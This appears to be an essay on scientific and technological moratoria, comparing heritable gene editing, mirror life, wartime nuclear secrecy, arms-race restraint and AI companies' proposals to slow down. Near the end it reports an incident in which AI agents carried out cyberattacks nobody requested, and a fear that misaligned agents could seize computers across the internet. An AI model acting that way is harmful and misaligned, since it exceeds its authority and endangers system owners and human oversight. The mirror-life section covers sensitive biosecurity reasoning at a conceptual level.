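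The Chinese scientist He Jiankui ignored it less than three years later. At the second summit, in November 2018, he announced the birth of twin girls, Lulu and Nana, and claimed to have edited their genomes to make them resistant to HIV (Foong, 2025, *Call for a 10-Year Moratorium on Heritable Human Genome Editing*). A Chinese court convicted him, and he served three years in prison. *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing* (Foong, 2025) summarizes a talk in which the Stanford law professor Hank Greely said that He Jiankui is now free and doing gene editing research again, without the Chinese government's support.

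In 2019, several leading scientists responded in *Nature* by calling for a global moratorium on all clinical uses of human germline editing. BioEdge's *Scientists split over value of moratorium on editing the human germline* explains that they wanted countries to agree not to allow any pregnancy with an edited embryo "unless certain conditions are met", rather than ban it permanently. Francis Collins, then director of the NIH, strongly backed them, but other scientists disagreed.

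The next major call came from people who make and study gene therapies. In May 2025, three of their organizations asked for a ten-year moratorium on heritable editing, according to the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025). Bruce Levine, a former president of one of them, said that scientists did not have the tools to make heritable editing safe and would not have them for at least ten more years. David Barrett, who runs another, saw no compelling medical need for it. The organizations wanted stronger legal bans, no academic or financial rewards for unapproved work, and restrictions on the equipment and materials needed to do it.

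These organizations would lose little from the moratorium they propose, since their members mostly treat patients in ways that don't affect later generations. They also have an interest in protecting the credibility of genetic medicine as a whole, which they warned a premature attempt could damage. These facts don't make their safety concerns less valid, but they do suggest that a moratorium has stronger support when a scandal would hurt a neighbouring field.

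The laws they want to strengthen already ban heritable editing in the United States, countries across Europe and much of the rest of the world, according to the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine. Companies are preparing for it anyway. ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025) repeated the three organizations' call that November because of news about commercial efforts to normalize the practice. In September 2026, Stein's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* reported on Origin Genomics, a New York company founded by Cathy Tie. The company is testing its technology on cells and hopes to show that the benefits of correcting disease-causing genes in embryos outweigh the risks.

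A company can do much of this work without breaking the moratorium, which covers pregnancies but not laboratory experiments. The research that scientists wanted to protect in 2015 may provide the safety evidence that would justify ending the moratorium. It also makes the moratorium easier to break, because better tools leave less work for the next person who decides to ignore it.

The moratorium's planned end date is also getting later. Ten years from May 2025 is May 2035, but in August 2026, Smith and Hunt (2026) argued in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* against heritable editing for "at least the next 10 years", or until at least August 2036. They also wanted the moratorium to last until strong ethical and legal frameworks exist. They may be right that nothing important has changed, but this is an example of Nick Bostrom's worry that people will keep renewing a temporary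 stop with the same reasoning each time.

The restraint on creating gene-edited children has succeeded in the sense that scientists condemned the only publicly announced attempt and a court punished He Jiankui, the scientist responsible. But an edited child looks like any other, so a more discreet scientist might have escaped notice.

### Mirror life

Many biological molecules have a handedness. The amino acids in proteins are almost all left-handed, and the sugars in DNA are right-handed. Chemists can already make some mirror-image molecules, which may be useful as medicines because the body breaks them down slowly. Mirror life would be an organism made entirely of such molecules. Nobody has created one. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (2026), from the American research organization RAND, says that scientists might be able to in 10 to 30 years.

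In 2019, many synthetic biologists liked the idea of creating mirror bacteria. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) describes a four-day workshop that February at which about 30 scientists and ethicists chose mirror bacteria as a project worth funding. No immunologist attended. The US National Science Foundation then awarded two grants totaling nearly $4 million, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025).

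The warning came from Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist outside this group who had been studying biosecurity risks with money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation interested in catastrophic risks. In February 2022 he described his worries about mirror life to the Stanford microbiologist David Relman over dinner, hoping to hear that he was wrong. Relman consulted immunologists and ecologists with the same hope, but none of them could reassure him. By late 2023 a larger group was trying to disprove the claim that mirror cells would threaten human existence.

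In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that the usual defences against bacteria might fail one after another against mirror life (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, *Confronting risks of mirror life*, 2024).

The immune system detects invaders largely by their shape, with receptors that fit molecules of the normal handedness. If it doesn't detect a mirror bacterium, it won't mount much of a response. Later defences might fail too. To produce many kinds of antibodies, the body first has to cut up an invader's proteins and display the pieces to immune cells. Experiments show that mirror proteins resist this cutting and don't reliably trigger antibodies. Ordinary bacteria get through small breaks in the skin and gut all the time, and a healthy body clears them, but mirror bacteria might stay and multiply.

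Outdoors, the viruses that kill bacteria couldn't infect mirror bacteria, and many of the microbes that eat bacteria might not be able to consume them. Mirror bacteria could therefore spread like an invasive species and keep infecting people, animals and plants. Adamala and colleagues concede that their analysis is uncertain and say most of them were sceptical at first.

They also reject biological containment, the solution that scientists adopted at Asilomar, because weakened mirror bacteria might evolve, somebody might make a mistake, and other people could repeat the work without the safeguards. New drugs might protect some patients, but nobody could treat every ecosystem. They consider the benefits small, since chemists can make mirror molecules without a living organism. They conclude that nobody should create mirror life "unless compelling evidence emerges" that it would not be extraordinarily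 dangerous. This is the prohibitory version of the precautionary principle.

Some of them gave up their own plans. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who had shared one of the 2019 grants, halted her research on mirror cells, according to illuminem's summary of a CNN report. John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute had attended the 2019 workshop and spent some 20 years on synthetic cells. He told Ornes that he started to feel ill as he realized where that work could lead. The group wants research on synthetic cells of normal handedness to continue, so he didn't have to abandon the whole field. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that the signatories don't believe anyone is now trying to create mirror bacteria.

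### Doubts about the warning

Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, expects mirror bacteria to compete badly with ordinary ones and survive poorly, according to Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*. He places them at about number 382 on his list of threats to humanity. Other critics point out that some sugars on the surface of cells already exist in both mirror-image forms, even in pathogens, and that the immune system recognizes both.

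Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China, who makes mirror molecules, thinks mirror organisms are far beyond present science. His main fear is that a broad moratorium would stop useful medical research along with dangerous research.

Timothy Hand, an immunologist at the University of Pittsburgh, had a similar doubt at first. He knew that mammals can make antibodies against almost any shape, so he didn't see why a mirror image should matter. He changed his mind when he looked at the earlier steps, in which the body has to detect the invader, and found those much more worrying.

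In September 2025 the US National Academies held a two-day workshop on the subject, at the request of a non-profit that grew out of the *Science* warning. The Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) records participants' individual opinions and no consensus. One participant said significant evidence needed to assess the threat was lacking, and another thought it was too early to choose measures to reduce the risk. Participants also suggested research that might narrow the disagreement, such as testing how the immune system responds to mirror components.

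Mirror life is an unusually good candidate for a pause because scientists can learn about the danger by studying harmless mirror molecules, as Adamala and colleagues recommend. Such experiments could show whether the immune system fails as they fear, but couldn't fully settle how a living mirror organism would fare in soil or seawater. Some uncertainty would therefore remain however long the pause lasted.

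### What institutions have decided

By late 2026 the signatories had persuaded many institutions, though few had adopted binding rules. *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation* (Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman, 2025) reports that Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety examined the analysis in 2025 and supported its main findings. UNESCO recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and other large philanthropic funders said they would not fund research leading to a mirror microbe. The UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers issued a brief on the risks in March 2026.

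WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) agrees that the potential harm is catastrophic and the foreseeable benefits are few, but it does not propose a ban. It says WHO is following the science.

The US government went further in July 2026, when it included the creation of mirror organisms in its ban on federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. The ban doesn't cover privately funded work.

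In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, RAND researchers Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) argue that the United States should clearly commit to not developing mirror life, even if it suspects that others are doing so. In effect, they treat it as what Katja Grace calls a suicide race, in which building the technology makes no sense whatever a rival does. This reasoning depends on everyone believing the warning about mirror life. Kalra and colleagues acknowledge that some people may reject it, or think they could control a mirror organism or use it as a weapon. They therefore recommend working openly with China from the start, since an agreement among American allies alone might provoke the competition it was meant to prevent.

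### What seems to help restraint last

The recombinant DNA moratorium held mainly because the field was small and its leaders took part. Comparing it with the two later cases suggests four conditions that help a moratorium hold.

| | Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Heritable editing | Mirror life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate profit | Little | Some, from prospective parents | Very little |
| Groups able to do it | Few | Many | None yet |
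| The line | Named experiments | No pregnancies | No organisms, but earlier steps are in dispute |
| Funders | A few public bodies, mostly supportive | Private investors can step in | Several have refused |
| Result so far | Held for about seven months | Broken in 2018 | Not yet tested |

This is one interpretation of three cases, and others might fill in some of the cells differently. The conditions also tend to occur together, so it is hard to tell which matters most. A technology that nobody can sell attracts few laboratories, and those laboratories depend on public or charitable money.

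Low profit probably makes a technology much easier to hold back, because fewer people have a reason to object. But profitability can change. In Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, Glass said he could imagine a drug company one day promising to build mirror life safely and asking the public to trust it.

Research is easier to hold back when few groups can do it, because each can see what the others are doing. Cuéllar and colleagues estimate that creating mirror bacteria will probably take more than ten years, and that a faster effort would need $500 million to $1 billion. He Jiankui needed far less money to edit an embryo.

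A clear rule isn't enough by itself to stop researchers. Everyone understood what "no pregnancies" meant, and He Jiankui broke the rule anyway. But because the rule was clear, nobody could seriously dispute that he had broken it, whereas scientists and officials are still arguing about which experiments count as gain-of-function research.

Where to draw the line also depends on how much harm a single violation could do. The restrictions on heritable editing stayed in place after one violation, though it may prove terrible for the children involved. With mirror life, as Kalra and colleagues point out, containment might become impossible as soon as someone first succeeds, so the line has to come earlier. Scientists disagree about how much earlier. Adamala and some others would stop before anyone makes a mirror ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins. Zhu wants to keep that option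 open because mirror ribosomes might produce medicines more efficiently. An earlier line is safer, but it forbids more useful research and gives more scientists a reason to oppose it.

Funders can stop expensive work without a new law, but only if enough of them agree. Cuéllar and colleagues warn that researchers refused by one funder may find another. Heritable editing is cheap enough for a start-up to finance, so refusals by public agencies have less effect on it.

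Maas found a similar pattern in his older cases. People were more likely to hold back alone when the technology would take a long time to build, had an uncertain payoff and offered no profitable uses along the way. Restraint was also more likely when a single institution controlled the work or the public disliked it. Mirror life fits this pattern only partly, because mirror molecules are useful well before anyone could build an organism from them. Maas thinks AI fits it much less well and expects restraint there to be harder.

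## What happened when one side in an arms race held back

Many of the technologies on Maas's list are weapons, and a country that falls behind in weapons may lose a war. If the race argument is right, anyone who holds back alone gives a less careful rival the lead. Four twentieth-century episodes can test this, because archives, interviews and defectors have since revealed much of what the rival was doing. In one, the hydrogen bomb, the United States considered holding back and decided against it.

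### Szilard's campaign for secrecy

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard began thinking about nuclear chain reactions in 1933 and feared from the start that they could lead to bombs. By 1935 he was proposing that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. According to Spencer Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), leading British physicists thought his chain reaction would not work, and they were right about the mechanisms he had in mind at the time. They also found scientific secrecy alien.

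In January 1939 physicists learned that a uranium nucleus splits when a neutron hits it. If each split released enough new neutrons, a chain reaction was possible. Szilard, by then in New York, asked Enrico Fermi at Columbia University to keep fission work secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the remote possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions.

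In February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris that he might soon cable to ask for secrecy. No cable came for weeks, and in March the French team published its finding that fission releases neutrons. The Columbia physicists had found the same thing but asked their journal to delay printing their results.

On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a detailed plan to physicists in Paris. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who was first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts in the meantime. Two prominent British physicists supported the plan, a rival group in Washington promised to cooperate, and Niels Bohr agreed despite his doubts, but the French physicists refused.

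Joliot-Curie believed in open science, but his team's other reasons for publishing resemble the race argument. They doubted that everyone would keep to such an unusual pact, which, as far as they knew, only two refugees had proposed. If others published first, they might lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power. They also thought copies would reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway, and that an American news release had already given the secret away, but the release concerned a different, harmless kind of neutron emission. Weart suggests that they might have taken the plan more seriously if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them. By contrast, the leaders of recombinant DNA research signed the 1974 letter.

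On 22 April 1939 the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission, which convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments. One of the Germans, Paul Harteck, later explained that scientific research had no support at the time.

Weart thinks the plan nearly succeeded and that its failure was disastrous. The French results helped start both the German and British programmes. But German chemists had discovered fission, and German physicists could probably have counted the neutrons themselves before long. An agreement in April 1939 might well have delayed everyone, but it seems unlikely that it could have kept the knowledge from Germany for the whole war.

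Secrecy succeeded a year later. Szilard withheld his own paper on reactors and persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to delay one predicting that reactors could make a new fissionable element, later named plutonium. In June 1940 two Berkeley physicists published the first step of that process without seeing its connection with fission. Other scientists protested, and Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded journal editors to send him and his colleagues all papers on fission. His committee held back the sensitive ones, expecting to publish them later with their original dates. Within weeks, American physicists had imposed total censorship on themselves without any government involvement. They restricted publication but did not pause the research.

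### The graphite measurements

Most early reactor designs needed a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. In the spring of 1940, Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few, so graphite would work. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the result secret, but he agreed when a senior colleague made the same request.

In January 1941 Walther Bothe measured German graphite and concluded that carbon was unsuitable. German scientists turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart argues that publishing the American figure for graphite might conceivably have changed the course of the war. *Piles of piles* (2020), a comparison of wartime reactor research in several countries, says that Bothe's experiment had profound consequences.

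Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, dispute this. They found that Bothe had used a wrong value for how carbon scatters neutrons, but so had Fermi, and it distorted both men's results by about a fifth. The bigger problem was that German graphite contained more boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly. With the error corrected, absorption in millibarns (the unit physicists use) was as follows:

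| Material | Absorption |
|---|---|
| Pure carbon | 3.2 |
| Best American graphite | 4.1 |
| Bothe's graphite | 7.7 |

American manufacturers could make purer graphite because they had an exceptionally pure petroleum coke. The main German manufacturer lost its American supply of coke in January 1940. Park and colleagues therefore consider Germany's choice of heavy water a rational response to a shortage of good material.

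The American figure would still have helped Bothe, since it would have shown him that impurities were to blame and not carbon itself. But another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, detected the boron a few months later, and his finding did not change the programme's course. A manager at the German manufacturer claimed after the war that it could have supplied a small quantity of purer graphite in 1940, but a graphite reactor needed hundreds of tons. Keeping the measurement secret probably made little difference.

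### The German lead that did not exist

The physicists who wanted secrecy feared that Germany would build a bomb first. In *The Peculiarities of the German Uranium Project (1939–1945)*, Popp and de Klerk (2023) report that the project employed fewer than 100 people and spent about $2 million, a thousandth of what the Manhattan Project spent. They found no work on a bomb. In June 1942 the armaments minister, Albert Speer, concluded that Germany would not have one during the war.

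Popp and de Klerk also argue, more doubtfully, that the German scientists deliberately avoided progress so as not to interest the Nazi leadership. In the historian Mark Walker's simpler explanation, German officials never paid for an industrial effort because they did not expect a bomb in time to affect the war. After the war, the Allies secretly recorded captured German physicists at Farm Hall, an English country house. According to Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall*, historians generally saw the transcripts as confirming Walker's analysis.

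The Manhattan Project began out of fear that Germany might build an atomic bomb first. By late 1944 an Allied intelligence mission had found that Germany was nowhere near having one, but the project continued. Joseph Rotblat is the only one of its scientists known to have left for reasons of conscience once the German danger had gone.

Secrecy failed against the Soviet Union, which was then an ally. *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* (Wellerstein and Geist, 2017) describes the first Soviet atomic bomb as a version of the one dropped on Nagasaki, built with the help of spies. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews two assessments of Szilard's efforts at secrecy. Katja Grace found that the efforts had limited or ambiguous success at best, though they probably made physicists more aware of how others might use their work. Toby Ord was more sceptical because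 of the Soviet spying.

### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. Most American atomic scientists had estimated in 1945 that this would take four or five years, and it took just over four. According to Herbert York's *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, nearly everyone in Washington was astonished anyway, because they had forgotten the estimate or had never heard it.

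Some scientists and politicians wanted to respond with a hydrogen bomb, then called the "Super", which might be 1,000 times as powerful as an atomic bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission consulted its scientific advisers, chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer. In October 1949 the eight advisers who attended the meeting unanimously recommended against an all-out effort to build the bomb, although they thought such an effort had a better than even chance of succeeding within five years.

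Six of them wanted the United States to renounce the weapon unconditionally. Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge, and thought that existing instruments would probably detect a test by anyone who broke it. All eight still supported making more atomic bombs and using small fusion reactions to make them more efficient.

In the General Advisory Committee (1949) report, the six replied to the race argument that an American programme would not deter a Soviet one, and that the United States could respond to an attack just as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs. They also thought it "by no means certain that the Russians will produce one within a decade". People later described the advice as opposing only a crash programme. When a lawyer put this to Oppenheimer in 1954, he replied, "No. It opposed the program", according to Time's *The Oppenheimer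 Case*. He also said that their opposition could not have been permanent.

President Truman rejected the advice and announced the programme on 31 January 1950.

### What the Soviet Union was doing

Soviet scientists were already working on a hydrogen bomb. Goncharov (1996), in *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program*, reports that a group of theorists started in June 1946. In March 1948 the spy Klaus Fuchs handed over detailed documents about American ideas. Soviet leaders thought the documents showed that the Americans might have made major advances, but the American work had low priority and had produced no practical result. In June 1948 the Soviet government ordered a study of whether a hydrogen bomb was possible, and by January 1949 Andrei Sakharov had described a layered design called the Sloika.

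Supporters of the American bomb were therefore right that the Soviet Union would not wait for them. But American decisions affected how fast the Soviet project moved. Lavrenti Beria, who oversaw it, made no new administrative decisions about the hydrogen bomb between a conference in June 1949 and the day of Truman's announcement. Within four days of the announcement, according to Goncharov's *The Race Accelerates* (1996), a Soviet committee discussed how to advance the work. Before the end of February, the government had ordered a one-megaton bomb by 1954.

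In November 1952, the United States tested a ten-megaton device that weighed some 80 tons and was not a usable weapon. In August 1953, the Soviet Union tested the 400-kiloton Sloika, which an aircraft could carry. Many people concluded that the Soviets were less than a year behind, or even ahead. But the Sloika could not be scaled up indefinitely, and the Soviet Union did not test a design comparable to the American one until November 1955. *Sakharov's H-bomb* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 1990) therefore puts the real gap at three years.

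### If Truman had followed the advice

York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, tried to work out what would have happened if the United States had held back and the Soviet Union had not. He assumed that the Soviet Sloika test of 1953 would have happened on schedule and prompted a large American programme.

| | What happened | York's most probable alternative | York's worst plausible alternative |
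|---|---|---|---|
| First American superbomb test | November 1952 | September 1955 to April 1956 | September 1955 to April 1956 |
| First Soviet superbomb test | November 1955 | 1957 or 1958 | November 1955 |

The United States would not have lost much in either alternative. It would already have had a 500-kiloton atomic bomb, slightly more powerful than the Sloika, and a larger stockpile. Turning a successful test into many usable weapons takes several years, so a few months' difference in the date of the first test would have mattered little. York thought the chance that American restraint would have led to an agreement was much less than even, but he considered the possible benefit worth the small risk.

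He expected a longer Soviet delay in the more probable case because Soviet scientists would not have learned from American tests that a better design existed. The archives partly support him. After the American test of 1952, Beria demanded every effort on the Sloika. A much larger American explosion in March 1954 convinced Soviet scientists that an effective design was possible, and they found it that March and April. But Goncharov reports that they had begun looking for a two-stage bomb before the 1952 test, and Wellerstein and Geist think their work on the Sloika helped them find the design. They might have found it without the American example, perhaps not much later.

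The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) suggests that the Soviets may have had another source of information about the American programme. Wellerstein and Geist find no sign of one in the declassified Soviet documents. York's conclusion doesn't depend on whether such a source existed, since his worst case already uses the actual Soviet date.

### The renunciation of biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and limit its research to defence. The United States destroyed its stockpile over the next few years without requiring the Soviet Union to do the same. In 1972 both countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production and stockpiling of such weapons but doesn't provide for routine inspections.

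The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s, and it expanded the programme after signing the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. It hid much of the work in Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organization set up in the early 1970s. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people, who prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Western governments were suspicious but learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992.

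On one reading, the Soviet Union exploited American restraint. It continued its weapons programme, built a larger arsenal than the United States had ever had, and killed some of its own citizens through carelessness. The treaty helped it hide the programme, and American officials who trusted the treaty had less reason to prepare defences.

On the other reading, the United States lost little by giving up biological weapons. Nixon's advisers considered them slow, unpredictable and dependent on the weather, and nuclear weapons already deterred an attack. Biological weapons were also cheap enough for poorer countries to copy, so the United States had an interest in discouraging everyone from building them. The six advisers of 1949 had likewise argued that a country with a large nuclear arsenal could do without another weapon of mass destruction.

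The second reading is more convincing, though Nixon's advisers may have underrated the weapons. American trials over the Pacific in the 1960s had suggested that germs released from aircraft could infect people across a large area. But an American arsenal would not have prevented the accident at Sverdlovsk, and the Soviet programme had existed alongside an American one for decades. If the United States had continued, there would probably have been two large programmes and no convention. The main loss was in defence, which the United States could have strengthened under the convention without making weapons.

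American restraint also failed to convince some of the people it might have influenced. Ken Alibek, a senior manager at Biopreparat who later moved to the United States, said he had believed the Americans were secretly continuing their weapons work too. Without inspections, he had little reason to change his mind.

### The nuclear test moratorium

In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons. It had just finished a large series of tests, and the United States and Britain were about to begin theirs. The United States and Britain went ahead, and the Soviet Union resumed testing that autumn. All three countries then stopped in early November, soon after talks on a test ban opened in Geneva. They had signed no treaty and relied on separate declarations. At the end of 1959 President Eisenhower said that the United States considered itself free to resume testing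 but would give notice first.

The moratorium lasted almost three years. Large explosions in the atmosphere were easy to detect, but American critics feared that the Soviet Union would test small bombs underground. No evidence has emerged that it tested any nuclear weapon in this period. Meanwhile, American scientists at Los Alamos carried out experiments with tiny nuclear yields, which their government did not count as tests.

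At the end of August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and it did so within two days. Sakharov had objected in July, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, overruled him. Soviet scientists carried out more than 50 tests by the end of the year, including the largest ever, at about 50 megatons. They must have done much of the preparation during the talks. The United States resumed underground tests two weeks after the first Soviet test but was not ready to test in the atmosphere until the following April.

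Critics of the moratorium took this as proof that the Soviet Union had used the pause to get ahead. It gained a few months, but it didn't overtake the United States, which had far more nuclear weapons and carried out almost 100 tests in 1962. The 50-megaton bomb was too big to be of much military use. Without the moratorium, both countries would probably have kept testing, producing more radioactive fallout and leaving the balance between them much the same.

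In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to ban all nuclear tests except underground ones. The Cuban missile crisis probably did more to bring this about than the testing moratorium of 1958–61. But the United States had learned from the moratorium to keep its laboratories and test sites ready in case the Soviet Union resumed testing, which made it less risky to stop.

### How often the race argument was right

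The claim that rivals will continue was right about the hydrogen bomb and biological weapons. It was only partly right about Germany, which continued on a small scale, and for almost three years it was wrong about nuclear testing.

The cases give much less support to the claim that whoever holds back will lose out. Secrecy did not stop American physicists from building the first atomic bomb. The United States remained the stronger nuclear power after the test moratorium and did not need biological weapons to deter an attack. If York is right, it could also have delayed the hydrogen bomb without much danger. In the last three cases, however, the United States already had a large nuclear arsenal, and a country without one might have lost far more.

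There is less evidence on whether rivals are more careless. The Sverdlovsk accident supports this claim, but the other cases say little about it.

People misjudged their rival in all four cases, and not always in the same direction:

| Case | What people believed | What was true |
|---|---|---|
| Fission | Germany might be ahead | It had no bomb programme |
| Hydrogen bomb | Soviet leaders feared major American advances in 1948 | The American work had low priority |
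| Biological weapons | Many Western officials thought the Soviet effort was limited | It was enormous |
| Test moratorium | American critics suspected secret Soviet tests | The Soviet Union was preparing to resume openly |

The missile race of the late 1950s, in which the Americans wrongly believed they were behind, is a fifth example. People may remember these famous cases partly because of the mistakes, so we can't use them to estimate how often countries misjudge their rivals. But a government that can't see what its rival is doing may race against nobody, as the Allies did with Germany, or, if it trusts an unverified promise, miss a programme as large as Biopreparat.

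## AI companies and the question of slowing down alone

AI companies, like the governments in those arms races, have to guess what their rivals will do. People inside and outside the industry have been asking them to slow down since 2023, and the companies have usually replied that none of them can do it alone. In 2026 two leading companies held back a little anyway.

### The letter of March 2023

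In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that asked all AI laboratories for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio.

The letter specified which work should stop and the minimum length of the pause, but it was vaguer about what would end it. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety rules that outsiders could audit. The signatories wanted every important developer to pause together, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies didn't agree to one quickly.

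No leading company announced a pause, and no government imposed one. Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, that July.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, sorted AI models into safety levels, loosely modelled on laboratory biosafety levels, with stricter precautions at each higher level. The company promised that if its models became more capable faster than it could put the matching precautions in place, it would stop training more powerful ones until the precautions caught up. The promise was unilateral and didn't depend on what anyone else did.

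Version 3.0 of the policy, published in February 2026, replaced that promise. It separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and an appendix on competitors sets out when the company would still hold back.

| | 2023 policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| When Anthropic would stop or delay | Its precautions fall behind its models' capabilities | It has a significant lead but no strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained |
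| Whether competitors matter | No | Yes |
| What ends the delay | The precautions are in place | It has a strong argument, or its lead has run out |

Anthropic made the race argument and added that a developer who stops can no longer do safety research on the most capable models. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that it wouldn't help anyone for Anthropic to stop training models while competitors raced ahead. The company also thought that one company could not implement some of the strictest security measures without government help.

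Chris Painter of METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, worried that without fixed thresholds the danger might grow gradually and never set off an alarm. The new condition in the appendix would also probably require a delay of a few months at most, because American AI companies are rarely further apart than that, according to Amodei, and it would not require a company in second place to delay.

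The old promise also had a serious weakness, because Anthropic could rewrite it and did. A voluntary commitment may be least reliable when competition is fiercest, which is also when people most need it.

### Why Amodei changed his mind

In January 2026, Amodei described AI as an existential risk but considered slowing it down fundamentally impossible, because autocracies would continue if democracies held back. *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)* (Puel, 2026) contrasts this with Amodei's position eight months later.

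Amodei was already under some pressure from employees when he published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September (Amodei, 2026). The essay argued that companies must slow the rate at which their models improve. It took up a phrase from "Pacing the Frontier", a statement that employees of leading AI companies had published in July. In the week before the essay, Puel reports, Anthropic employees warned that AI's current course could lead to human extinction.

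Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because companies were using AI to build the next generation of AI. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a group of AI agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for. He feared that within six to 12 months, equally misaligned but more capable agents could take control of computers across the whole internet.

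He proposed three steps, which companies and governments could take in any order:

1. Each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. They check that it keeps its safety commitments and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.
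3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone. Puel calls this the first time a laboratory had promised unilateral measures, though modest ones. That overlooks Anthropic's 2023 policy, in which the company promised something more demanding. The first step lets outsiders confirm that a company is slowing down, which would matter a great deal if several companies agreed to do so, but it doesn't slow anything down by itself.

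### What would a pause in 2023 have been for?

Amodei still thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of that period couldn't act coherently in the world or do much deception or hacking. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But researchers can learn a great deal from current models about what can go wrong. He thinks they could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gained them even a year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, and they used the time well.

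This is an argument about the option value of waiting. Amodei in effect thinks people would have learned too little from a pause in 2023 to make it worthwhile, but would learn enough from one now. Koh and Sanguanmoo came to a similar conclusion about the 2023 letter, and Bostrom also prefers a late pause to an early one.

But people can use a pause for more than learning about the danger. The biologists of 1974–75 used theirs mainly to agree on precautions. The 2023 letter called for much the same thing, and people don't need a highly capable model to write audit rules or decide who should do the audits. Amodei himself lists more time for public debate among the benefits of slowing down now. He also proposed outside evaluators in 2026, which would have been unnecessary if companies had agreed on them in 2023.

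His argument about technical research is stronger. Researchers might have learned little from six months of work on GPT-4 about systems that can act for days without supervision.

### Agreement from rivals, and some suspicion

Parekh (2026), in *'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'*, reports that the heads of rival companies OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed on the day the essay appeared. He also counts Microsoft's Satya Nadella among the supporters. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips used to train AI, had publicly opposed slowing down two days earlier.

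The agreement required little of the companies. The second step would bind them all at once, so none had to give up anything until the others did. Parekh describes the proposal as companies offering to slow down while asking the government to enforce the slowdown for everyone.

Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Washington and Beijing at first declined the proposal. The US government soon acted on the parts that didn't require anyone to slow down. During a state visit in September, the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. It also issued an Accord on Super Intelligence that, according to Amodei, encouraged companies to take steps similar to embedding evaluators.

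In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous but asks why the industry should be allowed to police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei, its chief executive, asked everyone to slow down. The leader does gain the most from a slowdown that keeps everyone in the same order. Amodei acknowledges this when he promises that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice commercial advantage or the American lead. His interest in the outcome is a good reason for someone else to set the limits, but it is weak evidence about whether limits are needed.

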